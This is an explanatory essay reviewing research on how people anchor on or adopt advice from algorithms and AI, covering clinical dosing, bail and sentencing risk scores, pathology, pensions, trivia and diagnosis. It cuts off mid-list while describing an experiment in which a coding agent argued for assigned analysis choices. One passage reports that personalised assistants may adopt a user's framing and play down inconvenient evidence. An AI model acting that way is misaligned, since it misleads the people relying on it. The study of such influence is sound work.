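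The figures also don't show how much weight the doctors gave the AI's suggestions. The researchers counted a 50-millilitre change as 50 whether it was an increase or a decrease, so chance differences between groups of doctors add to the total instead of cancelling out. A 90-millilitre change could mean that doctors adopted the AI's suggestion almost fully or moved only slightly towards it, depending on how far the suggestion was from what they would have given alone. A hospital that repeats the experiment can avoid both problems by using the earlier formula for comparing groups with and without AI.

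It is also unclear whether the changes were good for patients. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, and there was no agreed correct dose to compare the answers with. The tumour-cell estimates described earlier, by contrast, had a reference value.

Nagendran and colleagues don't claim to know what the doctors were thinking, but the time spent on each case is a weak clue. Doctors took about 79 seconds per case with the AI suggestion and 83 without it, a difference that chance could explain. If many had simply copied the AI's doses, they would probably have finished much sooner, though they may have read the case first and copied afterwards.

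Suggestions higher than what doctors gave alone also made their doses more spread out, while lower suggestions made them more alike. This may be because a dose can't go below zero, which limits how far a low suggestion can be from what doctors would have given. A high suggestion can be much further away, and if only some doctors follow it, the gap between them and the rest grows. A hospital that buys such a system to make treatment more consistent could end up with less consistent treatment for the patients who are prescribed the most.

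Asking the doctors for their opinions of the AI wouldn't have revealed who was following it. Those who rated the explanations as useful were no closer to the explained suggestions than those who didn't, and doctors with a positive attitude to AI weren't significantly closer to its doses than sceptical ones. A hospital therefore has to compare doses to find out how much the software changes its prescriptions.

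## Checking risk scores in bail and sentencing

A prison sentence has no true value to check it against, whereas a house valuation can be compared with the eventual sale price. Judges who read the same file can also differ widely. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring research in the courtroom, reports that experienced judges sentencing the same fictitious shoplifter chose anything from acquittal to fifteen months in prison. With so much room for disagreement, an outside number could move a sentence a long way without anyone noticing.

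### Sentences that followed a throw of the dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested whether legal professionals would be influenced by numbers they knew were irrelevant. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then set a sentence as if they were the judge. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

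Some participants may not have believed the statement, so in another experiment junior lawyers set the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give three or nine. Although 79 percent of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, the average sentence was about five months after a three and eight months after a nine, an anchoring index of roughly 0.5.

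The remaining experiment used a number that a judge might hear in practice. Participants read about a rape case and imagined a journalist calling to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given number of years, which was one for some participants and three for others. Their sentences averaged 25.4 months after the lower number and 33.4 months after the higher one, an anchoring index of 0.33.

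These experiments were small, with between 39 and 52 participants each. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined them with others, for a total of 29 studies and 8,549 people. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the two groups' average answers differed by 0.91 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.62 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little. If answers follow bell curves, a difference of 0.62 means that a random person from the high-anchor group gives a larger figure than a random person from the low-anchor group about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if anchors had no effect.

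Before the correction, lawyers and judges moved slightly less than laypeople (0.84 standard deviations against 0.94), but the difference could be due to chance. Clearly irrelevant numbers still moved people by 0.72. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from all fields, puts the average effect at 0.825, so legal decisions don't seem unusually resistant to anchoring. The meta-analysis also suggests that numbers people merely happen to see have little or no effect, but courts show judges risk scores so that they will consider them.

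None of these figures converts directly into months. A shift of 0.62 standard deviations could add many months to a sentence for a crime that judges punish very differently, but only a few days where the law leaves them little choice.

### Two experiments with reoffending scores

Courts in many American states use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Vaccaro and Waldo tested how scores from one such system, COMPAS, affect people's own predictions. They recruited 225 people online and showed them descriptions of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with each defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. Participants gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the descriptions, a second also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw the scores with a warning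 that they might overstate the risk for minority offenders.

COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. People who didn't see its scores were right 54.2 percent of the time, and people who did were right 51.0 percent of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Those who also read the warning were right 53.5 percent of the time. The warning's wording followed advice from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. It was supposed to make people cautious about high scores for minority defendants, so accuracy is a poor test of whether it worked. A better test would compare how much weight people gave those scores with and without the warning.

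In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three points for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. The participants' own scores averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. Vaccaro and Waldo calculated an average anchoring index of 57 percent. However, the two averages differ by 2.08 points, which is 35 percent of the six-point gap between the displayed scores for defendants in the middle of the scale. This suggests a smaller pull, unless most of the 40 defendants had very high or very low original scores, where the limits narrowed the gap.

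The two results are compatible. Suppose someone would give a defendant a 5 on their own, but always moves halfway toward the score on the screen. If the true score is also 5, seeing it changes nothing. If the experimenters raise it to 8, the person answers 6.5, and if they lower it to 2, the person answers 3.5. The habit can be detected only when the displayed score differs from the person's own.

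The experiments also measured different things. The first compared the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, and someone who raises their estimate of a defendant's risk from 3 to 4 will usually still predict that the defendant won't reoffend. Helpful and harmful changes in predictions can also cancel out, but they shouldn't do so completely if people follow good and bad scores equally often. COMPAS was right about 11 percentage points more often than the participants, so switching to its prediction in half of all disagreements would have made them about 5 points more accurate. The reported statistics are compatible with a change in accuracy anywhere from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of about 1. Participants therefore either changed few of their predictions or were more likely to follow COMPAS when it was wrong.

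Vaccaro and Waldo call the effect of the altered scores a cognitive bias. But their participants could not have known the scores were false, whereas the lawyers who threw dice knew where their number came from. Either way, the danger is that a person who checks a faulty score will carry much of its error into the decision about the defendant.

### What judges did when they saw a score

Vaccaro and Waldo expected judges to respond much as their online participants did. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a different system, the Public Safety Assessment, on real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The system uses an arrested person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to estimate whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. It then recommends either a signature bond, which lets the person go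 without paying, or cash bail.

A computer calculated the assessment for all 1,891 cases in the study, but a digit in the case number determined whether the judge received it. The judges could also read a police officer's account of the arrest and hear from the defence lawyer about the person's family and job.

On average, the assessment changed the judges' decisions very little. They imposed cash bail in 25 percent of cases without it and 26 percent with it. But the effect looks different when the cases are sorted by what the assessment recommended.

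| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Judges imposed cash bail more often when they saw a recommendation for it and less often when they saw one for a signature bond, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. Showing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from 69.9 to 75.5 percent, which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. If each case counts as independent, the plausible range for that increase is about 2 to 10 points, so it probably wasn't due to chance.

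The judges still often departed from the software's recommendations. When they saw a recommendation for cash bail, they chose a signature bond 48 percent of the time.

The experiment may understate the assessment's influence. The assessment adds points for a short list of factors, such as a pending charge or a previous missed court date. A judge who sees the result in half of all cases could learn the scoring rule and apply it to the other half, which would make the two groups of decisions more alike.

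### Whether following the score would have been better

Imai and colleagues also asked whether the assessment improved decisions. This is difficult to establish because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done if released, so they relied on the random assignment. Suppose each group contains 1,000 arrested people, with the same unknown number who would commit no new crime if released. If judges release 540 of the people who would commit no new crime in the group without the assessment, and 560 in the group with it, then 20 fewer people were needlessly held on cash bail in the second group. The calculation assumes that the assessment affects people only through the judge's decision.

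Showing judges the assessment produced no detectable improvement in their decisions. Following its recommendation in every case would have done worse than leaving the decision to judges, especially if needless cash bail is considered a serious harm. The assessment recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, well above the judges' own rate, and it did so needlessly more often for non-white people. On this evidence, the judges had good reason to depart from its recommendations.

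Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of risk scores on a larger scale, in Virginia sentencing. In an early version of their paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), they found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. The published version (2024) adds that judges departed from the associated recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing future crime. The scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

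Judges systematically departed from the score more for some defendants than for others, so they were using it selectively, whether or not their reasons were good. If they had simply anchored on the score and adjusted too little, we'd expect their decisions to be too close to it for every kind of defendant. But the study evaluates the adoption of risk assessment as a whole, so it can't separate anchoring from judges' willingness to follow a new policy.

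Mistakes in the sentences recommended under official guidelines provide a cleaner test, because a mistake changes the number without changing the crime. Bushway and Owens studied cases with such mistakes. For property crimes, they found no evidence that the recommendation itself affected judges' sentences, perhaps because judges handle so many of these cases. For rarer crimes with more complicated sentencing rules, both correct and incorrect recommendations had more influence. Bushway and Owens also found tentative signs that parole boards later undid some of the remaining effect.

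This seems to conflict with Englich's conclusion that expertise doesn't reduce anchoring. She compared experienced lawyers with inexperienced ones, while Bushway and Owens compared familiar crimes with unfamiliar ones. A judge with thirteen years on the bench may have a firm idea of the usual sentence for burglary but not for an offence that comes up once in five years. The judges might also have been easier to influence in the fictitious shoplifting case than in an ordinary theft, because they knew the defendant only from a file.

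### Why an experiment's figure may not apply in court

Participants in the COMPAS experiments saw the software's risk score and gave their own on the same scale. A judge has to turn a risk score into a decision about bail or a sentence in months. In Strack and Mussweiler's experiment with the Brandenburg Gate, an anchor for height had little effect on estimates of width, so a risk score might affect a judge's estimate of risk more than it affects the sentence.

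An AI system that proposed a sentence length in months would remove that step, and its proposal would resemble a prosecutor's demand. The dice experiments would then be the closer comparison, although a judge would have better reasons to consider a competent system's proposal than a dice roll. None of the experiments described here tested such a proposal with judges, so their anchoring indices and the Dane County figures can't predict its effect.

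Prosecutors' demands also illustrate why existing court files can't show whether risk scores influence judges. Englich cites studies of real files in which sentences closely followed the prosecution's demands. But prosecutors and judges both favour longer sentences for worse crimes, so demands and sentences would rise together even if the demands had no influence. The same problem affects any comparison of risk scores and sentences when the judge has seen every score.

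### What a court would have to record

To detect anchoring, a court needs to create a comparison before it starts using the score, and keep the following records:

1. **The score in every case, including those where the judge doesn't see it.** The software should calculate it each time and a computer should decide at random whether to display it. Without the hidden scores, Dane County's table would have had no first column of figures, and only the nearly identical totals would have remained.
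2. **A provisional decision, with the time it was made.** In cases where the score stays hidden, the judge should also confirm or change the decision later. This shows how often judges change their minds without any score. Since writing down a first decision may make judges stick to it, the court should ask for one in only a random part of its cases.
3. **The final decision and the reason for any departure from the score.** A judge who notes that the defendant has just found a job is using information that the software lacks.
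4. **Exactly what the judge saw.** If a clerk later corrects an error in the score, the court should keep the wrong version too, because such errors allow the kind of test that Bushway and Owens carried out.
5. **What happened afterwards**, such as missed court dates and new arrests, so that the court can also judge whether the score's influence did any good.

The court can't deliberately show judges false scores in live cases, because a defendant could go to jail as a result. It can use false scores in training sessions with closed cases, for example by running the test described earlier, in which people learn that the figure they saw belonged to a different case.

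Withholding real scores at random also requires many cases. A court would need about 970 cases with the score and 970 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement as large as Dane County's. A court that hears 400 such cases a year would need almost five years to reach that total, so smaller courts would do better to agree on one procedure and combine their records.

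## Reading errors made with wrong advice: partial adjustment or full adoption

An average weight of advice of 0.5 can come from an office where every valuer moves halfway to the software's figure, or from one where half the valuers copy it and half ignore it. If the valuers would correctly put a house at 300,000 on their own but the software puts it at 360,000, a lender who tolerates errors of up to 40,000 would accept every valuation from the first office and reject half of those from the second.

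The two offices also need different help. Valuers who blend their own figure with the software's may only need to know how much weight to give the software's figure. If half the staff have stopped making their own valuations, the employer has to find out why.

### Declining, adopting and compromising

Researchers often cite Soll and Larrick's *Strategies for revising judgment* (2009) for the finding that people move about 30 percent of the way towards advice. The paper's main point was that such averages combine different strategies. People tended either to choose one estimate, their own or the adviser's, or to average the two, and they preferred choosing. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Choosing works better when one estimate is much more accurate than the other and the person can tell which.

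Himmelstein (2022), in *Decline, adopt or compromise?*, built a statistical model that separates these responses. A person may decline the advice, adopt it whole or settle somewhere in between. If d is the share of answers in which people decline, a is the share of the remaining answers in which they adopt, and c is the average weight when they compromise, then:

average weight = (1 − d) × [a + (1 − a) × c]

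The British GPs described earlier declined the algorithm's advice in 29 percent of responses and adopted it in 27 percent, so d is 0.29 and a is 0.27 / 0.71, or 0.38. Their average weight was 0.54, which makes c about 0.61. When the GPs compromised, they therefore moved, on average, more than halfway to the algorithm's answer.

Separating the three numbers helps a manager see the effect of a workplace change. A warning might persuade some valuers to ignore the software and have no effect on the others. The average weight would fall, and a manager who looked only at that average might wrongly conclude that everyone had become slightly more careful.

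### How a half move can cross a cut-off

Many jobs involve yes-or-no decisions based on a numerical cut-off, so moving only partway towards wrong advice can reverse a decision. For example, a laboratory may need at least 25 percent tumour cells in a tissue sample before it can run a DNA test. Suppose the true figure is 30 percent, and a pathologist working alone estimates 30 percent. After seeing the AI's estimate of 10 percent, the pathologist settles on 20 percent. This estimate is below the cut-off, so the pathologist has made a commission error and a harmful switch without accepting the AI's figure.

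The smallest weight on the AI that takes someone to the cut-off is:

(own estimate − cut-off) / (own estimate − AI's estimate)

Here, any weight above 5 / 20, or 0.25, changes the decision. The table gives other cases where the true figure is above 25 percent.

| Own estimate | AI's estimate | Weight that reaches the cut-off | Result of a half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10 | 0.06 | 18, wrong side |
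| 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 20, wrong side |
| 60 | 10 | 0.70 | 35, right side |
| 30 | 24 | 0.83 | 27, right side |

A person who started at 60 and made a harmful switch must have moved most of the way to the AI's answer, but one who started at 26 may have barely moved. A count of harmful switches also misses large movements that stop short of the cutoff. A pathologist who goes from 60 to 30 has given the AI's answer a weight of 0.6, but the decision stays the same.

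Rosbach and colleagues describe overestimation as generally a more serious mistake than underestimation. If the true figure is 20 and the AI leads someone to estimate 30, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used this cut-off in their experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate, marked cells and an explanation on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half of the images and badly wrong on many of the others.

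The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, but their decisions at the 25 percent cut-off got worse overall. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert crossed the cut-off to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 were harmful switches, the 7 percent rate given earlier. Average error can fall while decisions get worse because some improvements don't affect a decision. For example, moving an estimate from 80 to 65 when the truth is 60 reduces the error but stays on the same side of the cut-off.

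In the 38 harmful switches, the final estimates were on average 24 points from the truth, so they can't all have been near misses at the cut-off. But that distance includes the expert's own initial error, and the count of 38 doesn't show whether an expert moved halfway to the AI's answer or copied it exactly.

In a regression, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored moderately on the AI, and more strongly when hurried.

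Neither conclusion is secure, because no group repeated the task without AI, and a regression can give an accurate AI a weight of about one half even when nobody has seen its estimates. The difference between the hurried and unhurried estimates has a similar weakness. The experts' first estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so they predicted the second ones less well. The regression would then shift weight from the first estimates to the AI's even if time pressure didn't change how the experts treated the AI. The normalised weight of advice also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, but it rises whenever answers become more erratic.

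There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, so the countdown didn't make them more common. The final errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, 28 points against 19, but they varied so much that chance could explain the difference.

The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, but this difference is poor evidence that the experts recognised bad advice. A similar difference could appear even if they ignored the AI and estimated each image afresh. Their new estimates would be scattered around the truth, and so would tend to be near whichever was closer to it, their first estimate or the AI's. If the experts and the AI made independent errors of similar size, and the true percentages varied widely, the AI's weight would be about 0.8 when the AI was closer and 0.2 when it was further away.

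Experts' normalised weights were 0.06 lower for each step up through four bands of experience. The more experienced experts may have trusted themselves more, or may just have repeated their own estimates more consistently.

### Pension savers who moved partway

The pension experiment gives better evidence of compromise, because Choi and colleagues assigned the aggressive and conservative recommendations at random. Of the people who revised their portfolios, 95 percent moved towards the recommendation they saw. They gave it an average weight of about one half, and most individual revisions lay between no movement and full adoption, so the average didn't come mainly from some people copying the recommendation and others ignoring it. Everyone had to fill in eleven percentages again, so copying the AI's portfolio was no more work than blending it with their own.

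The revisers also made changes that the AI hadn't suggested. Their typical revision was about three-quarters as large as the gap between their original portfolio and the recommendation, but only part of it moved them closer to the recommendation. They followed the advice more closely on some features than on others. The aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the conservative one did, and people who saw it ended up with about 14 points more in those products than people who saw the conservative one. The two recommendations also differed in how much money they put into a single product, but this difference had no detectable effect on the final portfolios.

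Some people may have held back because they thought their own portfolio was better. About 27 percent believed that their original choice had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, and only 3 percent were right. Those who were wrong moved 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for the others. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying what they had already done.

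The participants had chosen their own portfolios before they saw the AI's recommendation, so a final portfolio midway between the two doesn't show which one they started from. They could have started from the AI's portfolio and adjusted too little, started from their own and moved too little towards the AI's, or deliberately chosen the middle.

### Wrong answers to film questions

The results in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* look much more like adoption. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong.

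When accuracy wasn't rewarded, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right and people with access to it got 9.2 percent right. The share of "I don't know" responses and blanks fell from 36 percent to 6 percent in the first experiment and from 44 percent to 3 percent in a replication. The advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. The next table shows the results of an experiment in which the AI's answer appeared automatically, again with no reward for accuracy.

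| Response | No AI | AI's answer displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% | 7% |
| Wrong | 38% | 92% |
| "I don't know" or blank | 35% | 1% |

Wrong answers rose by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points replaced admissions of ignorance, and the other 20 replaced right answers.

Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle in *Momo* is has no estimate to blend with the AI's, so they can only decline to answer or adopt the AI's answer. Adopting it made sense when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but less sense when the researchers deducted ten cents for each one. Even with that penalty, people who saw the AI's answer declined only 7 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for people without AI.

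People who could consult AI were also more confident in their answers. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants who were not offered rewards averaged 76 out of 100 with access to AI and 30 without it. Part of the gap could come from people without AI rating their "I don't know" responses at zero, but even then their other answers would have averaged only about 36. High confidence in wrong answers fits attribute substitution quite well, because a person who is really answering "What is the AI's answer?" can be very sure of the answer to that question.

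Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM's news site, IBM Think, that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether" rather than weighing a second opinion. He and his colleagues contrast it with older research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards human advice. The contrast is weaker than it seems because the older research mostly used numerical estimates, and people can't adjust partway when the choice is between a green turtle and a purple one. When Choi and colleagues' participants could move partway towards an AI's advice, most of those who revised their answers moved partway.

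The film experiments also did not record participants' initial answers. They show that access to the AI made people do worse as a group, but not which people gave up a right answer. Some of the 92 percent would have been wrong without the AI.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender". According to a summary by Capraro and his colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither rewards nor time pressure removed the effect. Shaw and Nave recorded whether answers were right or wrong, but not how often people declined to answer. "Surrender" is a reasonable name for the outcome, but a right-or-wrong score can't establish that people stopped thinking about the question.

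### Doctors who accepted or rejected a diagnosis

In the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, each physician received wrong advice about two chest X-rays. Of the 138 radiologists, 38 made the wrong diagnosis both times, 39 were right both times and 61 were right once. Gaube and colleagues call physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", a label that suggests some doctors habitually adopt advice while others resist it.

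Two cases are too few to identify such types. If every radiologist had an even chance of being wrong each time, we'd expect about 35 to be wrong twice, 35 to be right twice and 69 to be right once. The actual numbers are close enough for chance to explain the difference. Chance can also explain the results for the 127 emergency and internal medicine physicians, who were wrong more often, in about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice. Of these physicians, 53 were wrong both times and 22 were right both times.

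In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before showing them the AI's. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's label on the screen, but no confidence value or explanation. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95 of the images, while the doctors' accuracy without it ranged from 54 percent among junior trainees to 79 percent among professors.

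With the AI, the doctors corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Only 13 of those 46 changes came after the AI had disagreed with the doctor. In the other 33, the AI's label matched the doctor's correct first diagnosis, but the doctor then chose something else. Yi and colleagues attributed these 33 changes to doctors reading the same image differently after three months.

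The 13 correct diagnoses that doctors gave up when the AI was wrong are 1 percent of the 1,300 diagnoses. But Yi and colleagues' figures imply that the doctor had been right and the AI wrong in only 41 to 46 cases, so doctors gave up a correct diagnosis in about 30 percent of them. When both had been right, doctors changed to a wrong diagnosis only about 4 percent of the time. The AI therefore probably caused most of the 13 changes, although doctors may also waver more over images that an AI misreads.

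Even so, accepting the AI's label was usually sensible. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the label 499 times, and they switched to the label in 395 of those cases. Because the AI misread only five images, it must have been right in at least 87 percent of the disagreements. The doctors' final diagnosis was right in 83 percent of them, so they would have done slightly better by accepting the label every time. Since everyone worked without AI first, some of the improvement may also have come from practice or from remembering the images.

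A doctor who accepts the AI's label may have stopped examining the ear, or may have examined it again and found the AI's diagnosis more convincing. The median time per image was three seconds in both rounds, so the doctors weren't noticeably faster when they saw the AI's answer. But three seconds is so short that copying the answer might not have saved much time.

### What the form allows people to answer

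A label can hide partial adjustment, just as a cut-off can. Suppose a clinician is 70 percent sure that an X-ray shows no pneumonia. The software marks it as pneumonia, and the clinician's confidence drops to 45 percent. If the form accepts only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the clinician's answer would appear to be a complete reversal, even though they are close to undecided. A clinician who stopped looking at the X-ray and copied the software's label would leave the same record. In the experiment with photographs of faces, a probability slider revealed shifts that a yes-or-no question would have hidden.

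For this reason, the diagnostic studies can't show whether people adjusted too little or substituted the AI's answer for their own. The pension experiment fits incomplete adjustment better than copying, although people may have adjusted from their own portfolios. The film experiments come closest to showing substitution, because people abandoned answers that were right, or their admission that they didn't know, and became more confident. To strengthen that case, researchers would have to record each person's first answer and then check whether each wrong final answer matched the AI's.

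An employer can learn more from error files by changing what the form collects. If the decision depends on a cut-off, the form should record the number as well as the decision. The employer can then calculate the smallest weight on the AI's answer that would have caused each harmful switch, and look first at the switches that only near-complete adoption could explain. If the answer is a label, the form should also ask how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. In offices where people answer before seeing the AI's answer, it should ask this both before and after they see it. The form should also let people answer "I don't know". Without that option, Capraro and his colleagues would have seen the fall in accuracy but missed the disappearance of doubt.

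## Comparing advice that agrees with advice that contradicts

A valuer who has put a house at 300,000 may accept a software figure of 305,000 more readily than one of 360,000, because it fits what they already think. They may also keep their 300,000 but feel surer of it after seeing the closer figure. If the software gives 360,000, they may move a smaller share of the way towards it than they would towards a closer figure.

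These three effects can each occur without the others, and each can be sensible, though people often call them all confirmation bias. An employer needs different records to detect each one. Readier acceptance shows up in the answers people change, reassurance in their confidence, and the discounting of distant advice in their weight of advice.

### Accepting advice that fits one's own view

A clinician who never looks at the AI's label will appear to accept every label that matches their diagnosis and reject every one that doesn't. A higher acceptance rate for matching advice is therefore weak evidence that agreement makes people more receptive.

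This makes the best-known study of professionals harder to interpret. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's triage recommendation when it matched their own judgment of the patient. Some of that difference would appear even among psychologists who ignored the AI.

Ignoring the AI wouldn't explain why the psychologists also trusted the matching recommendations more. But trusting an adviser more because it agrees with you can be reasonable. Suppose a clinician who is right about 90 percent of X-rays tries a new AI that is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right 50 percent of the time). If their errors are independent, the good AI will agree with the clinician 82 percent of the time and the useless one 50 percent. A single agreement therefore raises the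 chance that the AI is good from 50 to 62 percent, and a single disagreement lowers it to 26 percent. The clinician would be wrong to count the same agreement twice, once as evidence that the AI is good and again as a good AI's support for the diagnosis.

Advice can also match a stereotype when the person has no view of the particular case. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, 904 people were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a group, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern didn't appear. They suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal had just broken over the Dutch authorities' use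 of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but the only direct evidence on civil servants here is a negative result.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias in pathology. The study appears to use the same 28 experts as the tumour-cell experiment described earlier. The experts' final estimates were closer to the AI's when the AI's error was similar to the error in their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as false confirmation, in which an AI's error reinforces an expert's. However, an expert who tends to overestimate will probably do so again and end up near an AI that also overestimates, even if the AI has no influence. This study also lacked a group that repeated the task unaided, so it can't rule out that explanation.

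People may also favour agreement when they choose whom to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from three AI advisers and later selected advisers for new tasks. Their preferences shifted towards advisers whose recommended decisions matched the participants' own values. The later stage also gave the advisers different roles and let participants decline AI help, so the shift may have more than one cause. If someone picks an adviser because it tends to agree with them, its later agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

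### When agreement should make someone more confident

Two people who reach the same answer independently have good reason to be more confident in it, but less so if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a clinician diagnoses 70 percent of 1,000 X-rays correctly and an AI diagnoses 85 percent correctly. The table shows how often they are right when they agree, depending on how many mistakes they share.

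| Mistakes they share | Cases in which they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (independent errors) | 640 | 93% |
| 100 | 750 | 87% |
| 150 (all of the AI's mistakes) | 850 | 82% |

As the clinician and the AI share more mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes less reliable. In the last row, the AI's agreement reassures the clinician about 150 wrong diagnoses, and the AI never contradicts a correct one. If the AI made exactly the same mistakes as the clinician, they would agree about all 1,000 X-rays, and the chance that the clinician was right would stay at 70 percent.

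An AI and its user can make the same mistake because they rely on the same information, such as a blurred image or the same few neighbouring sales. A conversational assistant may also repeat the user's mistake if it knows what the user thinks. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes how personalised assistants may adopt the user's framing of a question and play down inconvenient evidence. If such an assistant agrees with 95 percent of a clinician's right diagnoses and 90 percent of the wrong ones, its agreement should raise the clinician's confidence in a diagnosis from 70 percent to only 71. The clinician can get a more useful second opinion by asking without revealing their own diagnosis.

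*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports six experiments in which advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident, even when they kept their original number. An employer who records only valuations would miss this effect. A property valuer might report 300,000 with or without the advice, but one who feels sure of that figure may skip a second inspection of a damp cellar.

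In the experiment with photographs of faces, however, agreement barely raised people's confidence, though by Kovach and colleagues' benchmark it should have raised it more. So people can gain too little confidence when an adviser whose errors are independent of theirs agrees with them, and too much when the adviser tends to make the same errors they do.

### Giving less weight to distant advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. *Effects of distance* found instead that people give less weight to both very near and very distant advice than to advice in between. They gave near advice little weight largely because they often saw no point in changing an estimate that was almost the same.

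People can give a more distant suggestion less weight and still move further towards it. A valuer who gives a weight of 0.6 to a figure 20,000 away moves their estimate by 12,000, while one who gives a weight of 0.4 to a figure 60,000 away moves theirs by 24,000. In the six experiments, people moved further as the distance grew, but less than proportionally. A badly wrong figure can therefore distort a judgment more than a slightly wrong one, even though people treat it more sceptically.

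Pálfi and colleagues found that British GPs who used a cancer-risk calculator gave its figure an average weight of 0.54. This weight dropped only slightly when the figure was very different from the GPs' own. Telling half of the GPs how researchers had developed and tested the calculator's algorithm made no detectable difference.

Whether people should discount advice that is far from their own estimate depends on how the software fails. If its errors follow a bell curve of known width, the best weight is the same at every distance. But software can also fail completely, for instance by looking up the wrong address. In the earlier example, with typical errors of 20,000 for the valuer and 10,000 for the software, the best weight on the software was 0.8. Now suppose that for one house in twenty the software values the wrong property, whose price typically differs from the right one's by 100,000.

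| Distance between the two figures | Chance that it is the wrong property | Best weight on the software |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 40,000 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 26% | 0.59 |
| 80,000 | 84% | 0.13 |

A valuer should barely discount the software's figure when it is moderately far from their own estimate, and nearly ignore it when it is very far away. The GPs followed roughly this pattern, but their discounting increased much less steeply with distance.

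### An AI agent with randomly assigned preferences

Most of these studies gave people a number or a label. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI did much of the work and argued for particular choices along the way. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who report the experiment in full in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professionals who specialise in estimating cause and effect to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate how well a farm advisory programme worked, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

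On the way they faced four choices, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- **Comparison:** adjusting for differences in the farms' levels, or comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences)
- **Farms covered:** all the cooperative's members, or only those in the programme
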